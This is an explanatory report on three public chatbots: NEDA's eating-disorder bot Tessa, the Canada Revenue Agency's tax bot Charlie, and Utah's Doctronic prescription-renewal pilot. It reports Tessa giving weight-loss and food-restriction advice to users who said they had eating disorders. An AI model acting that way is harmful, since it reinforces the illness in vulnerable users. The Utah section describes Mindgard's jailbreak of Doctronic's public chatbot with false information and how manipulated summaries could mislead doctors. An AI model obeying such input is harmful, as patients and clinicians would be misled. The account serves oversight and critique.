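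The union filed a charge on 3 April and withdrew it at the end of May, before the labour board had ruled on it, according to NLRB's *NEDA* (2023). Meisenzahl explains in *The American Prospect* that the staff chose to negotiate severance pay instead because they could have lost the case and got nothing. Their union organiser also thought that even if they won, NEDA would probably rehire them and then dismiss them again by lawful means.

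### Sharon Maxwell's conversation

National Public Radio reported the closure on 24 May, and the news drew people to the bot. One of them was Sharon Maxwell, a consultant on eating disorders who had struggled with one since childhood. She had criticised NEDA before and was sceptical about Tessa.

She began by asking, "How do you support folks with eating disorders?" The bot's answer mentioned healthy eating habits, so she asked for tips. She also asked whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder", according to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* The bot said yes. It gave her a weight-loss target, told her to restrict what she ate, and suggested tracking her food intake and weighing herself often.

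Maxwell described the exchange on Instagram on 29 May. Sarah Chase, NEDA's vice-president for communications, replied "this is a flat out lie", according to The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023). Maxwell sent screenshots, and Chase deleted her comments.

Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, then tried the bot for about fifteen minutes. She told it that she had gained weight and hated her body, and that her therapist had advised her not to lose weight because she had an eating disorder. Tessa told her to approach weight loss in a "healthy and sustainable way" by exercising more and eating a balanced diet. When she asked how much less to eat, it gave her a daily figure. Jamie Drago, who works for a treatment company, got similar advice.

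NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

### Why ordinary dieting advice was dangerous here

Doctors told the Wall Street Journal for an earlier story, *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), that advice like Tessa's could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. It is not appropriate for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. For many people with an eating disorder, restricting food and constantly checking their weight are part of the illness. Conason told the Daily Dot that the bot was encouraging those behaviours while confirming the patient's belief that losing weight was important. Maxwell said that everything Tessa suggested had contributed to her eating disorder.

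The website's audience made this worse. Conason pointed out in Yahoo Life's *An eating disorder chatbot was shut down after it sent 'harmful' advice* (2023) that people often visit NEDA's site when they are only starting to think about changing. If they get dieting tips there, they may conclude they can carry on as before. Eating disorders have some of the highest death rates of any mental illness, so delaying treatment is serious.

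Much of Tessa's advice would have been unremarkable on a general health website, whereas New York's bot got the law wrong. A filter for false statements might have passed every sentence of Tessa's answer. The answer was harmful because of who was asking, which Conason had stated plainly.

Michiel Rauws, Cass's founder and chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the bot's data came only from authoritative sources and that its generated answers carried disclaimers. Even if so, authoritative pages about losing weight are normally written for the general public rather than people with eating disorders. The disclaimer did little to help, because it told users to consult a healthcare provider, and Conason had already told the bot that her therapist advised against losing weight. Drago asked why nobody had blocked dieting questions altogether. That would have been an obvious safeguard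 for an eating-disorder charity, and users would have lost very little.

### The bot in the trial and the bot on the website

In the first days after the withdrawal, nobody involved explained clearly what kind of chatbot Tessa was. Thompson called it a "closed system" that could only return set replies. In a statement published in TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, she quoted Rauws as "still trying to determine how a closed system allowed this type of content". When the Wall Street Journal asked Rauws whether Cass had added AI, he said some of its chatbots were generative but did not say whether Tessa was one.

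The following week, Rauws said that Cass had upgraded its chatbots in 2022, some months after Tessa's launch, and that the upgrade included an "enhanced question and answer feature". Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) explains that this feature used generative AI, so Tessa could now compose answers the researchers had not written.

The trial results therefore applied to a different product. The women in the trial worked through a fixed series of conversations, and every reply about food or weight came from a script. On NEDA's website in 2023, anyone could ask the bot their own question and get an answer that nobody had read beforehand. The bot had the same name and still offered the Body Positive course. Maxwell told Yahoo Life that it gave her ten eating tips and, when she asked if they would help her lose weight, replied with information about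 the course. The bot was apparently mixing generated answers with the old script in a single conversation, and a visitor had no way to tell them apart.

The audience had also changed. The researchers had screened out women who already had an eating disorder. NEDA meant to do something similar, but Maxwell and Conason both reached the bot, mentioned an eating disorder and got dieting advice.

It is also unclear whether anyone was still reading the transcripts regularly. Rauws told the Wall Street Journal that when users pointed out flaws, Cass could fix them in less than an hour, which suggests that the company relied at least partly on complaints to find flaws. People exchanged roughly 25,000 messages with Tessa over the holiday weekend. At the original team's pace, one person could have read that many lines in about ten to twelve hours.

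### Who knew and who agreed

Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about the changes and that it "did not and would not have approved them". She believed the bot was still running on the original closed system, and she told TheWrap that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Rauws said the change was part of NEDA's contract and that Cass had kept to the contract's terms.

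Both could be right. A contract may let a vendor upgrade its software without asking each time, and a customer may sign it without realising what an upgrade could include. The press reports do not quote the contract, so it is unclear whether it allowed this upgrade. NEDA's claim that it did not know about the new feature fits how it behaved. Chase had assured Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script", according to *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*. A charity that knew about the feature would have been foolish to promise that to a journalist.

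The researchers seem to have known no more than NEDA. Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in Tessa's development, and in May she was still telling NPR that it couldn't "go off the rails". After Tessa was withdrawn, she told WIRED that the weight-loss advice was not part of her team's programme and that she did not know how it had got there (*An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice*, 2023). Her team had chosen scripts because, she said, "A.I. isn't ready for this population". But Chan and colleagues had suggested that if the scripted bot proved effective, its conversations could help to train an AI-driven successor. Cass added a generative feature before anyone had published a trial of such a successor.

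NEDA had at least one earlier warning. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating-disorder charity in Massachusetts, complained that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks and choose fruit. NEDA passed on her screenshots and the wording disappeared. Rauws says the reply was part of the script and had nothing to do with generative AI, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it.

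One possible explanation would fit both statements. Cass's platform came with its own ready-made modules, and Chan and colleagues had switched off most of the irrelevant ones during their study because they kept interrupting the course. If one of these was active again in 2022, Tessa could have sent a prewritten reply that the researchers had never seen. This is a guess, and neither side has offered it.

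Rauws also described a second incident, in early 2023, when NEDA told Cass that an answer from the new feature had broken its guidelines. He would not give details, citing privacy, and Thompson said she did not know what he was referring to. If he is right, somebody at NEDA had seen a generated answer months before Maxwell did, though they may not have realised it was generated. Either way, Thompson's statement to the Wall Street Journal that about 5,200 people had used Tessa without complaints before the holiday weekend is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots.

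NEDA staff could have found the fault at any time, without access to the software, by typing in Maxwell's first few questions. The volunteer Faith Fischetti tried the bot after the March email and got links unrelated to what she had asked. This was a different fault from the one Maxwell found, but it was already a poor sign for a service about to lose its human alternative.

### The "bad actors" explanation

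While it was still investigating, NEDA suggested that Tessa had been attacked. Thompson told VentureBeat that traffic had risen by 600% and that Cass had seen "nefarious activity from bad actors trying to trick Tessa". In HuffPost's *The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot* (2023), she said that the bot had been "attacked and somehow was able to go off the pre-approved programmed responses".

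The known conversations don't show anyone jailbreaking Tessa. Maxwell asked how the bot helped people with eating disorders, what healthy eating habits it recommended, and whether she could lose weight safely. These are about the most predictable questions an eating-disorder charity could receive. Conason wrote as a patient might, using what she said were the kinds of questions and comments that many of her clients struggle with. Both women were testing the bot, but neither told it to ignore its instructions or play a character.

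The explanation also has a logical problem. If Tessa could send only prewritten replies, a user trying to trick it could at worst have made it send the wrong one. So either someone had written the dieting advice in advance, or Tessa was no longer limited to prewritten replies. Cass later confirmed the latter.

Traffic rose because news reports had just announced that a charity was replacing its helpline with a chatbot, and people went to look at it. Cass later told the Wall Street Journal that these visitors had asked many questions about weight loss and healthy eating. Some may have been malicious. Rauws distinguished them from people who "tested the service out of concern". He thanked those people and apologised for the harmful messages. But the quoted statements from NEDA and Cass include no example of a hostile message, and the bot gave dieting advice to people who had not sent any.

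Thompson stressed that only about 25 of the weekend's 25,000 messages, or 0.1%, were harmful, but added that even this was unacceptable. The figure, which came from Cass, may understate the problem for users, because the total presumably includes greetings, users' own messages and many replies unrelated to weight. If each user had one conversation of 20 messages, there would have been 1,250 users, and as many as 25 of them, or 2%, could have received a harmful message. The share would be higher among people who asked about losing weight. An eating-disorder charity would most need to know that last rate, but it does not appear in any of the statements.

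### A course and a helpline

In a trial, the scripted Tessa slightly reduced worries about weight and shape among women at risk of eating disorders, and may have prevented some cases. The dieting advice that Tessa gave in 2023 did not come from the programme tested in the trial, so it does not undo that result. Fitzsimmons-Craft worried that the scandal would distract from people who cannot get treatment and might benefit from such tools.

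Even a flawless Tessa could not have done the helpline's work. WHYY describes a volunteer's conversation with a suicidal 11-year-old girl who had told her parents about her eating disorder. They said they didn't believe in eating disorders. Tessa's course was not meant for someone so young or already ill, and the girl needed someone who could respond to what she had just said. In emergencies, the helpline's paid staff took over conversations like this. Tessa's crisis module reacted to certain phrases, and in the researchers' transcripts it had mistaken a healthy resolution for a suicide threat.

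Many of the volunteers had also recovered from eating disorders. Harper thought talking to somebody with the same experience was part of what helped. Fitzsimmons-Craft agreed that Tessa was not a "listening ear, maybe like the helpline was", and described it as a tool for learning strategies. Her trial had not compared the bot with the helpline or measured how well the bot handled a crisis, so it could not justify replacing the helpline with the bot.

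NEDA eventually took the same position. Thompson told VentureBeat that a chatbot "cannot replace human interaction" and that NEDA had never intended Tessa as a replacement. On 7 June she said that two separate decisions "may have become conflated". If so, NEDA's leaders contributed to the confusion, because the board's chair told staff about a "transition to Tessa" and the email to volunteers also linked the two decisions.

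NEDA had a better argument for closing the helpline than for promoting the chatbot at the same time. A person in danger should not have to wait a week for a reply from a volunteer without crisis training, and NEDA recommended that people in crisis contact 988, the national suicide and crisis line, instead. But many callers were not in immediate danger and wanted to find treatment or talk to someone who understood the illness. The chatbot's month-long course on body image could not replace that help. Fischetti asked why NEDA could not keep both, with a chatbot to direct people and a human service to talk to them.

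### Since the withdrawal

NEDA closed its helpline at the start of June 2023, days after Tessa went offline. Meisenzahl reported later that year that the charity no longer offered any help by phone or online chat. The National Alliance for Eating Disorders, which runs its own helpline, received a record number of calls that summer, though a staff member could not say for certain that the closure was the reason.

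NEDA told Upworthy Science that it would bring Tessa back once it was confident the bot would run on its original rule-based design. More than three years later, in October 2026, the "Get Help" menu on NEDA's home page listed a screening tool, a treatment directory and advice on helping someone else, but no helpline or chatbot. UNC's *National Eating Disorder Association (NEDA)*, a guide for students and staff, also lists NEDA's free and low-cost support groups and directs people who want to speak to a therapist by phone to the National Alliance.

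Other researchers have continued with scripted bots. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a rule-based bot that gives a single session of support to people waiting for treatment. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people who used another rule-based bot in the first six months after its public release. Fitzsimmons-Craft has worked on a chatbot that encourages people with eating disorders to seek treatment after an online screening.

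## The Canada Revenue Agency's tax chatbot

In February 2020, the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects Canada's federal taxes and pays many of its benefits, launched a rule-based chatbot called Charlie. It took general questions about filing a tax return, and the agency warned that it was still "learning about the CRA". In October 2025, the Auditor General, Karen Hogan, reported that Charlie had answered 2 of 6 test questions accurately. Six questions are too few to show precisely how often Charlie was wrong. Hogan's office tested the agency's telephone staff much more thoroughly, and on some questions the staff did even worse than Charlie.

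Nardi (2025), in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, reported from parliamentary documents that the agency had spent more than C$18 million on Charlie since the 2018–19 financial year. It spent C$13.67 million on salaries, not counting employee benefits or travel, and C$3.21 million on IT consultants. The article does not itemise the remaining C$1 million or so. People asked Charlie more than 18 million questions over nearly six years, at a cost of about a dollar each. Some were not about tax, and in 2024 the agency classed nearly 180,000 interactions as "chit chat".

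The agency also told Parliament that Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" had once been 70%. Nardi takes this to mean that 30% of answers in the agency's own tests were wrong. That is probably right, though "threshold" could also mean a pass mark.

### Six questions

Hogan's audit, *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025), is about the telephone service and discusses the chatbot, Charlie, in two paragraphs. The auditors asked Charlie and other publicly available online AI tools six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly, and the other tools answered five. The auditors also found that Charlie's answers were brief and gave little context.

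The audit does not list the questions, name the other tools, or explain how several tools came to share one score. It also doesn't separate false answers from failures to answer, which usually do less harm.

Hogan gave a parliamentary committee a partial explanation (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*). She said Charlie "was only populated with general personal income tax information", so it had a hard time with business taxes. At least two of the six questions were therefore outside its material, and the two on benefits may have been as well. The audit doesn't break down the results, so Charlie could have correctly answered both of the questions it was built for, or neither.

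This doesn't excuse the agency. Business owners use its website too, and the thousands of people who asked Charlie about business income tax in 2025 had no obvious way of knowing that it held nothing on the subject. But the remedy depends on the cause of the low score. If Charlie lacked material, the agency needed to add some or make the bot say that it could not help, whereas wrong answers about personal tax would need correcting. Anthony Housefather, a Liberal MP, noticed that the audit made no recommendation about Charlie and asked whether the agency should scrap it. Hogan called that "a management decision".

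### What two out of six can show

Suppose Charlie had some true accuracy rate, p, across all questions of this kind. The chance that it would get two or fewer right out of six is

(1 − p)⁶ + 6p(1 − p)⁵ + 15p²(1 − p)⁴.

If Charlie's true accuracy is 78%, the chance of getting two or fewer right is about 2.5%. If it is only 4%, the chance of getting two or more right is also about 2.5%. Statisticians call the range between these two rates the exact 95% interval. So on this test, Charlie's true accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

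The headline on Nardi's article called Charlie "wrong most of the time". That may be true, but the test can't establish it, because an accuracy of three in four would still fall inside the interval. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #22 for Science and Research in the 45th Parliament*, the Conservative MP Jagsharan Singh Mahal cited Charlie and asked the minister for AI whether all government AI gives wrong answers most of the time.

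If Charlie had been 90% accurate on this mix of questions, it would have scored two or fewer out of six about once in 800 tests. At 70%, the agency's own figure, it would have done so about once in 14. Even with only six questions, the score is therefore good evidence that Charlie was not highly reliable, but it is only weak evidence against the agency's figure.

The comparison with the other AI tools is shakier. Their 5 out of 6 has a confidence interval of about 36% to nearly 100%, which overlaps heavily with Charlie's. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, considers every way to split the twelve answers, 7 right and 5 wrong, into two groups of six. Of the 924 possible splits, 224 produce a gap of three or more right answers, so p is about 0.24. If Charlie and the other tools were equally good, a gap this large would turn up roughly one time in four. Researchers usually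 want less than one in 20.

Strictly, Fisher's test is meant for two separate sets of questions, but here both sides answered the same six. A paired test counts only the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong. Based on the published scores, there were either three such questions, all of which the other tools got right, or five, of which they got four right. The p-values are 0.25 and 0.38 respectively, so the conclusion doesn't change.

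None of this shows that Charlie was as good as its rivals. It was probably worse on business tax because, by Hogan's description, it had no material on the subject. The scores add little to that evidence.

A larger test would narrow the interval but would not correct for how the questions were chosen. The arithmetic above assumes a random sample of what people ask, whereas the auditors picked equal numbers of questions on individual tax, business tax and benefits. Individual taxes made up about 72% of telephone calls in 2024–25, so even sixty questions split this way would have given business tax and benefits too much weight. An operator who wants to know how well a bot serves the public should draw questions at random from its logs. About 400 would be enough to estimate its accuracy to within five percentage points.

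The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), another part of the Canadian government, ran three larger trials of its bot AI Answers, which draws only on federal websites. Each trial had between 1,763 and 3,222 questions, and the office reported accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7%. If it marked every answer, chance would shift these figures by only about one percentage point either way. But the office was marking its own product, so the marking may have been lenient, and a large sample would not correct for that.

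### The people who answer the phone

Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 167 calls to the agency's contact centres and asked general tax questions. They also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each of three areas. Some of those callers asked general questions, and others asked about their own accounts.

| Area | Auditors' calls: accurate | Auditors' calls: complete | Recorded general questions: accurate | Recorded account questions: accurate |
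|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% | 80% | 71% |

The 17% figure is much more reliable than anything known about Charlie. The agency counts 50 general calls about individual taxes. If staff answered 8 or 9 of them accurately, the confidence interval runs from about 7% to 31%, which is too low to reasonably blame on bad luck.

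According to CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station, Hogan said that Charlie's 33% was "a little more accurate than reaching an agent" with a question about personal taxes. But Charlie's score covered all three areas, while the agents' 17% covered only personal taxes, where they did worst. At the accuracy rates in the table, an agent answering two questions from each area would get about 2.5 out of six right on average. Charlie got 2, so this evidence doesn't show which was better.

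The agency accepted the findings but objected to how people were using them. Its *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* points out that general enquiries make up only about 20% of calls, and that the 17% applies to 50 of the 167. It adds that general questions are harder because the answers often depend on a caller's circumstances. The agency's own reviewers, who check more than 100,000 recordings a year, put accuracy at 92%.

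Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for the agency, went further in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2025). He said he would take the sample of 100,000 over 167 "any day". He also suggested that the auditors had marked harshly, saying that if the filing deadline of the 30th fell on a Sunday, an agent who gave that date instead of the Monday would have been "deemed inaccurate". His example can't have come from that spring's April deadline, because 30 April 2025 was a Wednesday. Giving a caller the earlier date would have done no harm. If the auditors did mark such answers as wrong, the 17% figure overstates the danger to taxpayers, but Long offered no actual case.

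He is wrong to prefer the larger sample, because most of its 100,000 calls concern individual accounts and are weak evidence about general questions. The agency's reviewers also marked generously. In a sample of reviews that the auditors rechecked, the reviewers had rated every business-tax call accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of those calls accurate and only 50% complete. One reviewer had passed a call after checking a single answer, although the others were wrong.

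The agency is right that most calls go better than the 17% implies. Hogan's figures support this for account questions about individual taxes and benefits, but not for business taxes, where accuracy was 71%.

The recordings support a stronger objection than Long's. When real callers asked general questions about individual taxes, agents were right half the time, three times as often as when auditors called. Real callers may ask easier questions, such as how to contact another part of the agency. But these figures also rest on few calls, about ten in each area if a fifth of the 51 recordings were general. Any objection that 167 calls are too few to judge the telephone staff applies even more strongly to the six questions put to Charlie.

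### A new bot under the old name

The agency already had a generative chatbot in public use when Hogan published her findings. The agency's briefing papers, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), describe a "beta" that answered more than 1.5 million questions between April and August 2025. The beta drew on about 6,000 of the agency's web pages. In November the agency expanded this to more than 18,000 and added more complex business topics, such as tax credits. Nardi dates the switch to generative AI to November, but the briefing papers show it came earlier.

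Press coverage of the audit, including CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), describes the Charlie that Hogan tested as rule-based, so the 2-out-of-6 score belongs to the old bot. The new bot is still called Charlie, for example by a columnist in The Globe and Mail's *I tried out Charlie, the CRA’s AI-powered chatbot. Here’s how it went* (2026). It is still blamed for the old bot's bad test, just as Tessa was still credited with a good trial after its software changed.

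The larger collection should help fill the gap that Hogan identified, since the bot can now find pages on business tax. But there are also more wrong pages it could retrieve, such as one on corporate filing deadlines when an employee asks about their own deadline.

The agency told Parliament that tests before release suggested accuracy of "approximately 90%". Nardi's account does not mention how many questions the testers used, who wrote them, or whether incomplete answers counted as correct. The agency said it could not determine precisely how many answers were correct in live use "without conducting a comprehensive review of all interaction transcripts".

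That is true of the exact number, but an estimate would be enough. If the bot is about 90% accurate, a random sample of 400 transcripts would estimate its accuracy to within three percentage points. The agency already reviews more than 100,000 telephone recordings a year, and a typed conversation takes less time to check than a 16-minute call.

The Canada Revenue Agency does not appear to have published an accuracy rate for the chatbot's live use in 2026. Its *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reports 445,000 chat sessions and 657,000 questions between 23 February and 30 April of that tax season. If the 90% accuracy rate from the tests held up, around 66,000 of those questions got an inaccurate answer. The agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) gives a 92% accuracy rate for telephone staff but none for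 the chatbot, which it recommends, among other online tools, as a way to find "reliable answers in minutes".

The other evidence is anecdotal, and its two good replies are an even smaller sample than the six questions. The Globe and Mail's columnist asked how to declare royalty income and was impressed by the answer. The National Post, Nardi's newspaper, asked the bot in December 2025 why it had cost C$18 million. The bot replied that the context it had been given did not cover this and suggested contacting the agency. That was the right response to a question that none of its source pages covered, and a better one than the New York bot's false statement that no regulations existed.

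### What to compare a tax bot with

Canada's Taxpayer Bill of Rights promises complete, accurate, clear and timely information. Neither Charlie nor the telephone service came close to that standard in the audit. If the agency required perfection, it could not offer telephone service at all, but the standard is still useful for planning how to respond to mistakes. For example, the agency can waive penalties and interest, case by case, when its own wrong information caused the problem.

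The official website is a tougher comparison than the telephone because the generative bot draws on the agency's published pages, so in principle its users could have read the answer there. The bot is worthwhile only if it helps people find and understand the right rule more often, or faster, than searching the website would. An agency could test this by giving two random groups the same tax problems, one with the bot and one with the website alone, and comparing their answers. Hogan's auditors did not run such a test, and their brief did not require one.

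Comparing Charlie with phone agents who are right 17% of the time makes the bot look better than it should, because that figure comes from the agents' worst subject. Agents also answer questions that Charlie could not, since about 80% of calls concern the caller's own account. A bot like Charlie could have handled perhaps 2 million of the roughly 10.4 million calls that agents took in 2024–25.

One advantage of the bot is its availability. In 2024–25 only about a third of calls reached an agent, and people who chose to speak to one waited 31 minutes on average. Without the bot, someone who can't get through may guess or ask a general-purpose chatbot. This advantage shrinks as phone service improves. The agency hired more staff in the autumn of 2025 and reported that the share of callers it served had risen from 35% to more than 70%.

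In 2026, the Canada Revenue Agency's *The level of service you can expect from the CRA* advised people to check the website first, then try the chatbot, then look in their online account, and finally call. People who followed this advice brought the chatbot questions that the website had not settled. Those questions were probably harder than average, which is another reason to measure accuracy on real conversations.

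The agency could use AI to help its telephone agents as well as to answer taxpayers directly. In the auditors' test calls, agents kept the caller on hold for 27% of the conversation while they looked something up or transferred the call. In The Canadian Press' *Watchdog says tax code is 'completely nuts' and calls for simplification, automation* (2026), the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, who examines complaints about the agency's service, said AI might help agents understand a problem and see what the agency had told people in similar situations. He also thought the agency could make better use of chatbots for the public. A trained agent is more likely than most taxpayers to notice when the software has found the wrong page. But given how often agents got general questions wrong in 2025, the agency would also have to test how accurately they answer with the software's help.

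## Utah's prescription-renewal chatbot

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions. The chatbots in New York, at NEDA and at the Canada Revenue Agency could only give people information. Doctronic, a private telehealth company, runs Utah's chatbot, and the state has promised not to enforce some of its licensing laws against the company during the trial. Security researchers then jailbroke another of Doctronic's chatbots, and most members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The state refused, and by October it had also approved an AI system that writes first prescriptions.

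### The agreement

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator suspends some rules for a limited, supervised trial. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to manage it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can suspend a rule only if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. For the prescription-renewal chatbot, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses the state's health professionals.

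The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms. The parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It lasts 12 months, and Doctronic may ask for one extension of up to 12 more.

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. A generative chatbot then asks what the medicine is for, whether it works and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. If the answers fit Doctronic's guidelines, the system sends a pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist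 can also ask for a doctor at any point. Each renewal costs $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note on the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore.

The agreement lists 192 medicines, including blood-pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and asthma inhalers. The bot may not start a patient on a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs, a legal category that covers opioids and other drugs prone to abuse.

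The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion seems to conflict with the list, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The memo itself mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, and thyroid tests among the results that can inform a renewal.

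Doctors check the bot's work in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists several things to measure, such as how often the doctors agree with the bot, but sets no score the bot must reach before moving to the next stage.

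Every month, Doctronic must tell the office how many requests the bot accepted and denied and how often doctors agreed. It must also report complaints and any harm to patients that it learns of. If Doctronic breaks the terms and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the breach, the agreement lapses and the licensing division can enforce the law as usual.

The division has agreed not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or to discipline doctors merely because their names appear on the bot's renewals. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic has to protect the two state agencies from claims. But the office found one clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another capping damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient would need more than 50 renewals in six months to raise the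 cap above $200. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. *Healthcare AI*, a later set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, lists clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

The agreement is explicitly not a state endorsement of Doctronic. But the Utah Department of Commerce titled its January news release *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, a title that could easily have led patients to think the state was endorsing the company.

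### Mindgard's jailbreak

In March 2026 Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security flaws, announced that it had gotten Doctronic's public chatbot to make unsafe statements about drugs and vaccines by feeding it false information. This was a jailbreak in the strict sense, unlike anything in the known conversations with Tessa.

Mindgard tested Doctronic's free health chatbot, which is open to anyone in the country, not the renewal system in Utah. Mindgard also sells security testing, so it gains from alarming findings. But Doctronic has not denied that its chatbot produced the statements. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, its co-chief executives, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, said that all language models have such weaknesses. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, largely agreed and called the result an indictment of the whole industry more than of Doctronic.

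Doctronic's handling of the warning is harder to defend. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, Mindgard contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message on 25 January that the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish. Doctronic closed that ticket too, two days later. This doesn't prove a fault in the Utah system, but the state relies on Doctronic to report complaints and injuries.

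Pavelle's main defence was that the Utah system is "structurally different". It can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, he said, and it checks doses against outside databases. A user might talk the chatbot into promising something dangerous, but the promise would not change the code that issues prescriptions. He added that Mindgard's false information affected only one session, so other users never saw it. Two of the examples that Axios reported involved controlled drugs, which the pilot excludes.

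The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy took a similar position in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. The office accepted that Mindgard's report had identified possible weaknesses under attack, but concluded that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". That conclusion is reasonable for typical users, because they don't try to jailbreak the service.

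Outsiders can't check Pavelle's description. Garraghan said Mindgard "would not be able to prove or disprove" that a separate version of the chatbot existed. An attack test on the Utah system itself would answer the question. The state has since started an independent evaluation, but its slides describe "third-party validation of reported data", which might not include such a test.

### What it would take to harm a patient

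A jailbreak could cause a harmful renewal in Utah only if the renewal bot accepted false information, as the public bot did, and that information influenced the decision to renew. The medicine would also have to be on both the approved list and the patient's record, and the pharmacist and the reviewing doctor, if there was one, would have to miss the problem. If Pavelle is right that fixed code controls the drug and the dose, a jailbreak could at most obtain a renewal that the bot should have refused, and could not triple anyone's dose.

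The person doing all this would usually be the patient. Pavelle doubted that there was "a large black market for statins", and few people would go to such trouble for blood-pressure tablets. Someone determined to get a renewal could more easily lie. Surescripts can confirm that a pharmacy dispensed a medicine, but it has no record of side effects that a patient denies or doesn't recognise. Patients mislead human doctors too, though a doctor who can see the patient or their test results has some chance of noticing.

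Notes passed to clinicians are a more plausible route to harm. Doctronic offers users of its public chatbot a video visit with a doctor, and Axios reported that a malicious user could influence the medical summaries the system produces. Harm would follow if a summary presented a false statement as fact and a doctor wrote a prescription because of it. Pavelle said that no Doctronic programme supplies controlled drugs, whatever appears in a conversation or a note. If so, people seeking opioids, who have the most obvious motive to manipulate a summary, couldn't get them from Doctronic's own doctors, but the policy doesn't bind doctors elsewhere who receive the same summary.

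The doctors who review renewals in the pilot judge each case from the information the bot has gathered, so if a patient gives the bot a false history, the doctor starts with the same false history. Doctors can more easily catch the bot's mistakes in interpreting a patient's answers than errors in the answers themselves.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected to ordinary use of the bot and did not mention Mindgard. They argued that every refill is a chance to adjust a dose, check for side effects and decide whether the medicine still works, and that patients who skip that step may stay on poor treatment "for months or years".

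The members also complained that they had learned of the pilot only after it went live. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), said officials had in effect told members that the pilot was under way and they had no say in it. The state had signed the agreement more than ten weeks before announcing it. Doctronic's proposal, attached to the agreement, described the pilot as a chance for the medical board to learn and promised to share results with the board.

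The state refused the board's request the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor was approving every renewal, and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory and, in a footnote, said the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

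The state's main point was correct for April, but the board also worried about what would happen once doctors stopped approving each renewal. By the third stage, most renewals would reach the pharmacy without any doctor seeing them. The patient's usual doctor might not know about them either. Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that Doctronic leaves patients to inform their doctors, although it sends refill data to Surescripts, where other clinicians can find it.

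Two weeks after refusing, the office conceded much of the board's medical argument in its May memo. It acknowledged that a pharmacy record lacks the test results, diagnoses and doctors' notes in a full health record, and that this information matters most in treating chronic disease, as the pilot does. It also pointed out that ordinary care often falls short of the board's ideal. Covering doctors approve refills in batches with little individual review, telehealth companies renew medicines for people they have never met, and a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill without asking a doctor.

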